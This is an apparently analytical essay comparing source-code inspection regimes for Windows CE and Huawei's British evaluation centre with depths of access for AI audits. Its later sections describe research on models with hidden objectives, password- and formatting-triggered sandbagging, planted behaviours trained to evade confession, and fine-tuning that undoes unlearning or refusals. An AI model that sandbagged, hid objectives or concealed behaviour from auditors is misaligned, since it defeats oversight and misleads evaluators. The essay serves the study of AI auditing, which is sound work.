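|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 39 | 39 |
| Evaluations of single products | 42 | 24 |
| Evaluations of whole network deployments | 4 | 5 |
| Product builds whose source matched the binary | 8 | 8 |
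| Hardware requests that Huawei met late | 5 of 30 | 6 of 9 |

The pandemic caused most of the drop in product evaluations, because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building. The board does not make clear whether the eight builds of 2020 were new or the same eight as before.

### Source that does not match the binary

The centre had source code from the start, but it took years to show that this was the code running in Britain's networks. In 2011 its staff tried to compile the source and reproduce the binaries that Huawei had delivered to phone companies. They failed because, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the source for the features that British operators had bought.

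By leaving out code that the reviewers seemed not to need, Huawei prevented them from verifying the code they had. The centre's job was to protect British networks, so it seems sensible that Huawei sent only the code for what those networks used. But the delivered product was compiled from all the code, and nobody can reproduce the whole binary from part of the source.

In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the tools for building it, and the board believed that Huawei had supplied the full code since 2017. Even then the staff could not simply compile the code and compare the result with Huawei's binaries, because two builds of the same source often differ. A compiler may write the time, the names of folders on the engineer's machine, or its own version into the binary. The centre found that Huawei managed its build machines and source files poorly, which makes such differences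 hard to explain.

The fan program shows why unexplained differences matter. Its source switches the fan on above 80 degrees, and the comparison compiles to 83 F8 50 7E 05. Suppose the device in the field contains 83 F8 5A 7E 05, which sets the limit at 90. Reading the source more carefully won't reveal the change, because the source still sets the limit at 80. If the rest of the device's file matches the one compiled from the source, a reviewer finds the altered byte immediately. If ten thousand other bytes also differ because of timestamps and folder names, the reviewer has to account for every one before deciding that this one is suspicious.

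The NCSC wanted "binary equivalence", meaning that reviewers could easily link a build's source to its binary and explain any differences. The centre had verified this for one product by the board's previous report and for eight builds by the end of 2019. But Huawei achieved it through a special project for Britain rather than through its normal software development, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. The centre's staff also had to examine each version of a product separately, because a clean result for one did not apply to the others. In 2019, four British operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

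### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In 2020 the board wrote that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. By then the reviewers had the full source, a laboratory, and nine years of experience with the products. They could examine the code much better than in 2011, and they found that it was bad.

They found default passwords, weak cryptography, and errors that would let an attacker on the public network crash equipment or worse. Huawei's programmers did not follow the company's own rules for secure code, and many products relied on an outdated operating system from another supplier. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in the equipment that connects homes and offices, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the flaws, but the repair added a command that switched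 off some of the product's other protections.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was behind them. For AI audits, this means that deep access can give the auditor solid grounds for withholding assurance, and does not by itself produce high assurance. The NCSC also wrote that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

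Part of the shortfall did come from missing information other than source code. Huawei had announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve how it made software. The NCSC had not seen a credible plan for the money, and without one it could not judge whether future products would be better, however much of the existing code it read.

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list of companies subject to trade restrictions. The list included the centre, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it became harder for the centre to obtain testing tools. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged indirectly to Huawei. In July 2020 the government had announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, and the NCSC had advised operators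 to stop buying certain products. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected this to significantly reduce the number of new products the centre would evaluate. The centre was still operating when the board reported in June 2021.

### Who chooses where to look

Both cases show that an inspector needs proof that the source it reads matches the software that runs. A Windows CE manufacturer hardly had this problem with the shared source, because it compiled that source itself and installed the result on its own devices.

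An inspector also has to choose where to look. A manufacturer can often start with the part that fails, but nothing directs an inspector to a well-hidden fault. If an owner with something to hide picks the parts for inspection, they will leave out the ones that would reveal it.

The British board insisted on this point, writing in 2021 that the NCSC must be able to decide "in its sole discretion" which products the centre analysed, without legal or practical constraints. It raised this because a contractual matter, which it did not describe further, had limited the NCSC's choice in practice during 2020. The centre also depended on Huawei for equipment, and most of its hardware requests that year arrived late. The board accepted that these delays had done no harm, but an owner could obstruct an inspection through delay without refusing any request.

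A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a product has 100 components of equal size, and one contains a planted fault that anyone who examines that component will find. Under one arrangement, the owner lets the inspector see 90 components every year and always withholds the same ten. Under the other, the inspector can examine only ten components a year but picks them at random.

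If the owner planted the fault, it will be in the withheld 10 percent of the code, and the inspector with the other 90 percent will never find it. The inspector with 10 percent has a one in ten chance of finding it each year, or about 41 percent over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). An accidental fault could be anywhere, so the first inspector has a 90 percent chance of finding it in the first year, while the second inspector's chances are the same as before. An owner's offer of "90 percent of the source" therefore helps an inspector find accidental faults but not planted ones.

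### Partial inspection still finds things

A supporter of the Windows CE precedent can reply that this standard is too high. No inspector sees everything, and inspectors who see only part of a system still find faults and make its owners more careful.

The first half of the reply is right. A reviewer can find a fault with only the file that contains it, but needs all the files to rule out faults. Britain was better off with a partial inspection than with none. The British reviewers raised problems with Huawei's code from 2011 on, years before they had the full source or could match a single build, and in 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported.

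The evidence that inspection makes owners careful is weaker. Huawei knew that experts in Banbury were reading its code, and it had made public promises about secure engineering since 2012. Yet the board found "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products during 2020, even after allowing for the pandemic. Huawei fixed the faults the centre pointed out but kept producing new ones. Inspection may work better as a deterrent against deliberate back doors, since the discovery of one would have harmed Huawei far more than another report of sloppy code. The NCSC's view that the faults did not come from state interference is consistent with deterrence, but it is equally consistent with nobody having tried to insert a back door.

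Deterrence also depends on someone learning what reviewers found. From 2012 the Banbury centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, though the NCSC could delay telling Huawei if a flaw was serious enough, as it did in 2019. The board then published the main defects in an annual report. Members of Microsoft's programme could not disclose the code, and Microsoft let each government decide whether to reveal even that it had joined. The public would not have learned whether a visit to Redmond had reassured or alarmed a government.

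### Whether an AI audit is the same kind of task

Premise 4 is that auditing an AI system is the same kind of task as those Microsoft set its tiers for. This is mostly false for the Windows CE licences. Those tiers served companies that were building something and could learn from a failed test what else they needed to see. These companies managed with partial source, but that is poor evidence that auditors would.

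There are exceptions. A hospital can check whether a model summarises its patient records accurately by trying it on a few hundred records and counting the mistakes. The comparison with a device maker would be reasonable if auditors did only this sort of work, but the higher levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues define require much more.

The premise is much more plausible if auditors are compared with the governments in Redmond or the reviewers in Banbury. They too examined someone else's closed product and looked for harms that ordinary use might never reveal. The Banbury centre is the closer match because it reported to people who would never see the code.

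Repairing premise 4 in this way makes it harder to defend premise 3, that no party needs what the owner withholds. Microsoft arranged for security reviewers to see the parts of its source code that it kept off the website. Huawei sent its reviewers only the source code that seemed relevant to Britain, and they could not establish that any of it was running in British networks.

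## Depths of access to an AI system and who has them

Microsoft's access tiers can't be ranked on a single scale, because the parties that saw the most source code could not always do the most with it. Access to AI systems also varies in several ways at once, although most writers describe it on a single scale from black-box to white-box.

### From black box to white box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives definitions of access that later papers build on. The toy spam filter, with weights of 1.5 for each link and −4 for a known sender, illustrates these definitions.

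An auditor with black-box access chooses inputs, sends them to the system, and studies the outputs. The auditor can discover that the filter lets through a friend's message with two links but stops one with three. Someone who has only the developer's report can't do this, because the developer chose which tests to describe.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some of the activations. The auditor of the spam filter would also see the totals, −1 and 0.5, and would know that the second message was a close call. For a language model, the auditor might also see probabilities. The model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "Yes" to a request that it should always refuse. An auditor who sees only the answers must ask about 30,000 times for a 95 percent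 chance of getting at least one "Yes" (1 − 0.9999^30,000), while one who sees all the probabilities can read off the figure after asking once.

This view can also reveal the developer's secrets. Two totals are enough to copy the entire spam filter, since a message with one link from a stranger scores 1.5 and a message with no links from a friend scores −4. Secrets are harder to extract from a large model, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that evaluators could use a model's probabilities to work out details such as the size of its layers.

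White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). It lets an auditor change a computation partway through. For the message with two links from a friend, the filter computes 3 for the links and −4 for the sender. If the auditor replaces the −4 with 0, the filter marks the message as spam, which shows that only the sender's identity had prevented this.

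Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They say it permits every white-box technique that doesn't require a copy of the model, and they class it as a very light shade of grey-box access.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the system and uses it: training data, code, documentation, and internal test results. It lets an auditor trace a fault to its cause. The spam filter might treat mail from friends as so safe because its developer trained it on one office's mail from a year when nobody's account was hacked. An auditor couldn't learn that from the number −4 alone. Outside-the-box access is therefore separate from white-box access rather than a further step beyond it, and an auditor can have either without the other.

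### Where the authors disagree

The clearest disagreement is over fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) under white-box access. Their choice partly reflects the market, since AI companies have for years let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data without showing them any weights.

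Researchers also disagree about which level other features belong to. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the British defence think tank RUSI, places it one level higher. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, in their lowest level of audit, though Charnock and colleagues would call access to logits grey-box.

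The term "grey-box" can describe someone who sees nothing inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers investigations of AI systems that have caused harm. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that has built a product on another firm's model. The company has the logs, the prompts and a record of every tool the system used, but not the model's weights or activations. Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access with some outside-the-box information. In the forensics paper, the typical black-box investigator is a regulator who arrives after the incident and starts with the least evidence, despite having a public duty to find the cause.

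These differences matter to anyone who relies on an audit. A hospital that reads "we had grey-box access" can't tell whether the auditor fine-tuned the model, saw its probabilities, or only read the customer's logs. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose both their access and their methods. A list of what the auditor could do is more informative than a label like "grey-box".

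### Why one scale is not enough

Suppose one company gives an auditor white-box access to a new model for three days, with no documents. Another company gives an auditor black-box access for two months and shares its internal test results. The usual scale ranks the first auditor's access much higher, though that auditor may barely have time to set up its tools.

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time, each of which varies a good deal. A company may share only an assertion about its own tests. OpenAI did this for METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks, when it attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company may also share the full reports and transcripts, from which METR could have judged the matter itself. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run the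 tests they already have, but not design new ones or repeat those that failed.

More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. Output probabilities save an evaluator time, because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples. But extra documents are of little use to an evaluator with no time to read them, and a backdoor is very hard to find from a model's outputs, even with the entire training dataset.

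Charnock and colleagues group the components of access into three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and they suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little risk. AL2 adds probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the company's own tests, for models that are significantly more capable than the last. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in capabilities or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The levels hardly differ in time, since AL1 and AL2 both call for at least 20 business days and AL3 for more than 20. Companies can also mix levels, which is sensible but means that the label "AL2" alone may not describe what an evaluator received.

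Hurel and colleagues borrow these levels and apply them to seven kinds of access: access to the model's outputs, read access to its internals, write access to its internals, and access to its configuration, the data used to train and test it, the tools around it, and the hardware it runs on. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project.

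A Windows CE developer would recognise the distinction between reading and writing, because Microsoft also decided separately who could look at the code and who could change it. But developers had to read a file before they could sensibly edit it, so permission to change the code was worth little without permission to read it. With an AI model, permission to change the weights is worth a lot even without permission to read them. A customer can upload a few hundred examples, and the AI developer's computers will adjust the weights to fit them without showing the customer any of the weights. Another party might be allowed to examine every weight but alter none, and neither party has "deeper" access than the other.

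Brundage and colleagues grade assurance instead, from trusting the company to ruling out deception by it. Access is one ingredient of that, along with time, staff and methods. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, are easy to confuse with the ALs:

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and examines one system, mostly through its outputs.
- AAL-2 takes months at least. The auditor has grey-box access, interviews staff, and repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described.
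- AAL-3 takes years. The auditor has white-box access to all the company's models, and authority to examine anything else it considers relevant.
- AAL-4 is continuous, with inspections at short notice and checks on the hardware itself.

They guess, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, and the top two levels possibly in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

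The table sets the schemes side by side.

| Scheme | What it grades | Lowest level | Middle | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Access to the model, with outside-the-box information treated separately | Black-box: outputs | Grey-box: probabilities, some activations | White-box: everything, including fine-tuning |
| Charnock and colleagues | Model access, information and time | AL1: outputs, raw chain of thought | AL2: probabilities, fine-tuning | AL3: all activations and gradients, custom loss function |
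| Hurel and colleagues | Seven kinds of access, each at up to three levels | AL1: outputs, refusals | AL2: raw chain of thought, selected activations, fine-tuning | AL3: all internals, to read and to change |
| Brundage and colleagues | Confidence in the audit's conclusion | AAL-1: outputs and logits of one system | AAL-2: grey-box access, records, interviews | AAL-3 and AAL-4: white-box access to all models, then checks against deception |
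| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Evidence available after an incident | Black-box: inputs and outputs | Grey-box: logs, prompts, tool records | White-box: weights and training data |

The schemes match fairly well at the lower levels but diverge at the higher ones. A company could give an auditor everything in AL3 for one model, and the audit might still reach only AAL-1, because the auditor would learn almost nothing about the company's other models or how the company makes decisions. However, an auditor needs white-box access to reach AAL-3.

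### Who has what in late 2026

Ordinary customers have black-box access to the finished product, and some have had a little more. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as one of the powers of a white-box auditor.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that it went only to selected American organisations after a US government review. This is an access tier much like Microsoft's Premium programme, except that these organisations get a model that will do more, but no better view of how it works.

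The operator of a data centre may hold more of an AI system than any auditor does. Brundage and colleagues mention companies that transfer custom weights to a data centre under a customer's control. The operator of such a data centre could have the complete model on its machines, but it is not responsible for checking the model, and its contract may forbid it to try.

Outside evaluators have the right task but usually much less access to the model. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. They received limited information, much of which they couldn't verify, and had days rather than weeks to test. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security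 Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that METR's tests agreed with its own conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research, and it later reported similar agreement for Fable 5.1. This is better evidence than a company's word alone, but how much better depends on what METR could see. Brundage and colleagues note that companies set such access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

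Government institutes have had somewhat deeper access. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK AI Security Institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The institutes also received details of how the filters worked, their scores and their known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues regard this level of access as the state of the art.

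The arrangement proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get either company's newest models. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now withdrawn the request. That request may not fully explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had also paused some outside tests of its models' cyber skills after an incident during testing.

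The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had a different kind of trouble. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even with excellent access, an evaluator that answers to politicians may give outsiders little assurance if they doubt that it would publish an unwelcome result.

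### What the law requires

The strongest legal right of access is in Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed these fines from August 2026.

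Under Article 92, the Commission may request access through an API (an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs) or other appropriate technical means, "including source code". Source code is an odd example, because it reveals little about a model's behaviour, and Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box information. "Appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover weights and activations too, but the article doesn't name them, and a developer could argue that API access is enough for the evaluation.

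The Commission's Code of Practice for these models is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and believe that AL1 is the least a signatory can offer. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's, and they admit that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

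Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got at most about a quarter of that time, and would have fallen short of AL1 however much of the model they could see.

Researchers and campaign groups have no such rights under the AI Act. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, contrast it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. They argue that the AI Act should grant similar access, at least for systems it classes as high-risk.

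In the United States, federal government access is voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers may face a government access period of up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance. The 30-day maximum is close to the European standard, which is a minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks.

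The order also creates a tier for customers, in which companies designated "trusted partners" can receive advanced models early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for setting no public criteria for choosing them. The tests that determine which models fall under the scheme are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

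The administration finished the framework for this testing in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

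### How the tiers compare with Microsoft's

Like Microsoft, AI companies vary four terms: who qualifies for access, what they can see, what they can do, and what they owe in return. The resulting arrangements look different from Microsoft's.

Microsoft's rules about who qualified were sometimes arbitrary, but customers could find out what they were. The developer who asked about GWES learned that his company sold too few devices to qualify. An evaluator that wants access to a closed AI model usually has no fixed threshold to meet, because the AI company decides case by case. The British institute lost its access even though its qualifications had not changed.

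People can see much less of closed AI models than they could of Windows CE. By 2006 anyone could read the Windows CE kernel, and the debate was about access to the rest of the code. Nearly everyone who uses a closed AI model sees only its outputs, and people disagree about whether even a few specialists should see more.

AI companies have let customers do more with their models than they have let inspectors do. Microsoft likewise let manufacturers do more than government reviewers, but the reviewers at least saw more of the source code. By contrast, an outside evaluator with black-box access to an AI model may be able to do less than a customer who can fine-tune it. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can.

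Each side's obligations are the hardest term to compare, because Microsoft published its licences and AI companies rarely publish their contracts with evaluators. Manufacturers paid Microsoft for every device, while an AI company that wants an audit will often pay the auditor, who then has a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to be paid from another source at AAL-3.

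Access also varies in how long it lasts. Time limits mattered little to a Windows CE licensee, who had a copy of the code and could return to it whenever a bug appeared. AI evaluators are more like the officials who had two weeks in Redmond, because their time is limited too. Evaluators also have to request access again for every new model, so a developer can end their access by not renewing it.

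Premise 1, that an owner can give different parties different depths of access without publishing the product, is true for AI. Companies already do this, so the premise doesn't need Windows CE as evidence. But they have demonstrated only the shallow half of the range, from outputs up to fine-tuning and details of the safety filters. Windows CE doesn't show that the deep half is workable for AI, because Microsoft gave its licensees copies of the source code, and AI companies are afraid to hand over copies of their weights.

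Premise 2, that the owner can set each party's depth of access by its task, holds only in the limited sense that it did for Microsoft. The separate kinds of access make it possible in principle. An auditor verifying how much computing power a company used needs records and perhaps no access to the model, while one who suspects that a model is hiding an ability may need to fine-tune it. But the British institute had the same task when it tested Mythos 5 as when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so its task can't explain the difference in access.

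Matching access to risk, as Charnock and colleagues propose, is also circular. AL1 is for models that pose little risk, but the company normally makes that judgment from its own tests, before the evaluators arrive. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the company will in good faith offer the level of access least likely to uncover it.

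## What an auditor can find at each depth

Suppose a model will explain how to make a nerve agent in answer to one prompt in a million, and nobody knows which ones. An auditor with black-box access sends it 10,000 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them gets the dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 percent. The other 99 percent of the time, the auditor sees only harmless answers. If the public sends the model 100 million prompts a day, it will give the dangerous answer about 100 times a day.

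The auditor would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding the fault. That is feasible when each answer takes a second, but not when each test is a programming task that takes an hour. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who can test only the public version of a model may hit its usage limits before they have enough answers for a statistically significant result.

Premise 3 was that each party can do its task without what the owner withholds from it. If black-box auditors miss faults they would have found with gradients, activations or fine-tuning, the premise is false for AI audits. Several research groups have tested this by planting faults in models and checking which auditors find them.

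### How deeper access changes the odds

Auditors usually choose prompts to test for specific dangers. If one in 500 prompts about nerve agents gets past the model's safeguards, an auditor who tries 10,000 of them will almost certainly find one that does. Deeper access matters more for faults that nobody would think to ask about.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when the prompt ends with five particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible endings, too many to try. If each correct word makes the dangerous answer slightly more likely, even while that answer remains very rare, gradients let the auditor estimate all at once how much each of the 50,000 words would help in each position. The auditor tries the most promising few, keeps the best one, and repeats, which might take thousands of attempts instead of 10²³. But if the model reacts only when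 all five words are present, getting four right has no effect, so the gradients don't help and the auditor can only guess.

An auditor with access to activations can record them while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then fit a classifier, called a probe, that tells the two apart. The probe may flag a dishonest answer that seems honest from its text alone.

An auditor who can fine-tune the model may not need to search for the right prompt. If the developer has trained the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, a little more training may undo that, and the auditor can then ask directly.

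### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Developers sometimes try to train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how far an auditor's verdict on unlearning depends on access. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Including one version that other researchers had published, they had 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights.

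The table shows scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
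| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had worked, since no prompt attack raised the score by more than two points. Tampering restored nearly all of the suppressed capability. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluent text. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 training steps.

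Most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, because 16 steps is very little training. Some of these attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, so they may instead have taught it the subject again.

Tampering tests are also relevant to a closed model whose users can only send it prompts. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attacks. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might do. Testing with prompts can't do this, because it shows only the worst behaviour found so far, and there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The correlation comes from small models, however, and may be weaker in large ones.

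The comparison probably overstates how well black-box auditors would do. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find their prompts, and a third used the model's probabilities, so an auditor who saw only outputs could not have run them. Researchers can now repeat tests of this kind with *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects tampering attacks and defences.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its training process and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while the other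 three had its weights and training data. The game doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and a single failure could also be bad luck.

A later game tested whether auditors can tell that a model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that could help with a cyberattack might fail every hacking test and so reach the public with weak safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging.

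One of the sandbaggers, Cedar, was a version of a 70-billion-weight model that imitated a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a secret password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs, Cedar answered 8. With the password, it correctly answered 11. The weaker model made the same sort of mistake, so the wrong answer didn't look suspicious.

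The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed at full capability. The researchers also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had no sign that they had missed anything, whereas a device maker can tell when a component is missing.

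They then had 80 more hours to fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. One example was enough to make Cedar's scores jump, and they correctly identified Cedar. They also cleared one of the innocent models. But their correct suspicion of Oak fell from 93 percent to 49 percent because they ran out of time to train any model on the hacking test. Their final score was two out of five.

Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that fine-tuning on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. With enough time, the auditors would probably have identified Oak too. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had happened. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, but it would matter to one who has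 to decide whether the developer rigged the test.

The probes gave some correct warnings about one of the sandbaggers, and the auditors would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes more. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones.

The study had only two sandbaggers and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often auditors miss such faults. The researchers also directly trained the models to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. A model that deliberately underperformed without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist fine-tuning better than Cedar did.

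### When looking inside does not help

White-box tools had mediocre results in the largest test so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, making 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

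With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. White-box tools raised its average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the easier models, but lowered it by about 4 points on models trained more rigorously in secrecy. The best results, between 52 and 58 percent, came from three tools that did not use the model's internals. One forced the model to begin its answer with chosen words, another made it write the user's next message, and the third gave it raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. These tools beat chat only when a second AI wrote many varied prompts for them.

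One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The white-box tools often produced evidence that the agent couldn't use. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into features that ideally each correspond to a recognisable idea. For a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code, the features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but the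 models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent investigated these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

These results are good evidence that deeper access is not automatically better, but weaker evidence that auditors can do without it. Even the best tool failed in 42 percent of runs, and on the hardest group of models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might learn more from the same evidence. The researchers also planted each behaviour with a little extra training, which may have made it easier to find than one that arose by itself.

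The three successful tools also needed to make the chatbot write the user's side of the conversation or continue text with no chat format, which a customer usually can't do in an ordinary chat window. These permissions reveal very little about a model's internals, but a company could easily withhold them from an auditor and still call the arrangement black-box access.

### The case for testing from outside

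*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access, which has several advantages over deeper access. It doesn't expose the developer's code or data. Auditors can run the same test on systems that work differently inside, and it is practical to repeat the test after every update. They can also test a system before its release, on situations that have not come up yet. Most importantly, the evidence conclusively ties an outcome to the system. If a hiring tool rejects a candidate, the rejection is clearly the tool's output, whereas experts may disagree about what a pattern in its activations means.

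Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a presumption. Suppose an auditor sends a hiring tool 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool treats the two versions differently in 40 cases, and in 30 of those the man's version does better. If the tool were equally likely to favour either sex, it would favour men this heavily in only about one in 900 such audits. The auditor can reject the presumption of fairness without knowing anything about how the tool works.

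How much access an audit needs depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Consider a model that answers one dangerous prompt in a million. If the law presumes that a model is safe, 10,000 harmless answers don't rebut that presumption. If the law presumes that a model is unsafe, the developer has to show that the rate is below one in a million, which takes about 3 million harmless answers or stronger evidence from inside the model.

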